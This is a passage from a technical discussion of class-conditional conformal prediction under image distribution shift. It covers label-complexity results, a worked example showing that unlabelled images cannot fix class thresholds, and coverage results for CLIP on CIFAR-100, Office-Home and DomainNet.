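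The 75% coverage for the worst class in the earlier table doesn't fit this pattern. If the 50 sketches per class were split into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, coverage for the worst class should be about 56%. Averaging each class over several splits, or including calibration sketches in the test, would explain the higher figure. The results for 10 and 15 labels are a safer guide to the coverage a user would get.

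With 30 labels per class on ImageNet-R, CLIP's worst class had 67% coverage and fewer than 1% of classes were below the floor. Fifteen labels per class on ImageNet-Sketch amount to 15,000 labels, whereas a few hundred would be enough to recalibrate a single threshold and restore marginal coverage.

### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the thresholds

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved that no method can in general find the class thresholds from unlabelled images, such as sketches, even with an unlimited number of them. Their proof constructs two target distributions that look identical without labels but need different thresholds.

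Suppose a set of 1,000 sketches includes 80 clear marmots and 20 animals that could be marmots or minks. The marmot score is at most 0.6 for 90% of the clear marmots and at least 0.9 for all the ambiguous animals. If the ambiguous animals are minks, a marmot threshold of 0.6 gives the required 90% coverage. If they are marmots, they make up 20% of the class, so any threshold below 0.9 covers at most 80% of marmots. The images, the classifier's outputs and the labelled photographs are the same in both cases, so a method without target labels cannot determine which threshold is right.

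It could protect against both possibilities with larger sets. If the ambiguous animals are marmots, the class has 100 members and at least 90 must be covered. Even if the method covers all 80 clear ones, it must include marmot in the sets of at least ten ambiguous sketches. If the animals are minks, those ten labels are wasted. In general, the waste is at least

m(θ − α)/θ labels per image,

where m is the ambiguous share of all images and θ is their share of the class if they belong to it. Here it is 0.02 × (0.2 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.01. The proof establishes that some waste is unavoidable, but the amount can be small, and the proof doesn't estimate it for any real dataset.

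It also doesn't rule out methods that assume something about the shift. If only the class frequencies change, class-wise thresholds from ordinary photographs remain valid. If the relationship between image and label stays the same, a user who knows how the mix of images has changed can correct for it. A method without labels may also happen to work on a particular shift, but the unlabelled images can't guarantee that it will.

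Han and colleagues then calculated how many target labels would be enough. To estimate the thresholds of K classes, each to within ε, the total number of labels has to grow as

Θ(K ε⁻² log K).

The symbol Θ means that the necessary and sufficient numbers of labels grow at the same rate, apart from constant factors. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of labels, and doubling the number of classes slightly more than doubles it. The factor log K arises because every threshold must be accurate at once, and more classes give more chances for at least one bad estimate. The result assumes a fixed confidence level, a number of labels per class chosen in advance, and scores that are not too sparse near the thresholds.

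Their own procedure gives an idea of the constants. It guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that all classes reach their target coverage at once. It can set a finite threshold only if (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K), where m is now the number of labels per class and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 1,000 classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, m must be at least 101, about twice the number of sketches per class in ImageNet-Sketch. That many labels is only enough to avoid sets that contain every class, and accurate thresholds need more.

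Labelling images as they arrive requires even more labels when some classes are rare. In a simulation with 345 classes, the procedure needed 91 labels per class. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 345 × 91 random examples left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

### Class-wise thresholds on other image shifts

Han and colleagues ran fixed CLIP classifiers on three image shifts, none of them ImageNet variants. They used THR with a 90% target and compared a single threshold with class-wise thresholds, both computed from the original images. Each cell gives the result for the single threshold, then for the class-wise ones.

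| Shift | Classes | Marginal coverage | Average of the weakest tenth of classes | Worst class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean to noisy | 100 | 84% → 82% | 56% → 71% | 39% → 67% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98% → 97% | 82% → 89% | 19% → 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97% → 95% | 87% → 78% | 46% → 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

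Class-wise thresholds computed from the original images raised coverage of the worst-covered class in all three cases, which they did not do on ImageNet-Sketch. But on DomainNet they nearly tripled the size of the prediction sets and lowered average coverage across the weakest tenth of classes.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues averaged each class's coverage over ten splits before looking for the worst, which removes some of the noise. Their Office-Home and DomainNet tests also shift from drawings to photographs, and the single threshold covered more than 90% of the new images in both. Of their three tests, only the one on CIFAR-100 lowered marginal coverage below the target, and its pixel noise was mild. The ImageNet-Sketch test shifts from photographs to sketches, which is harder. Class-wise thresholds evidently still work under some shifts, but these results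 give little reason to rely on them when a model calibrated on photographs receives sketches.
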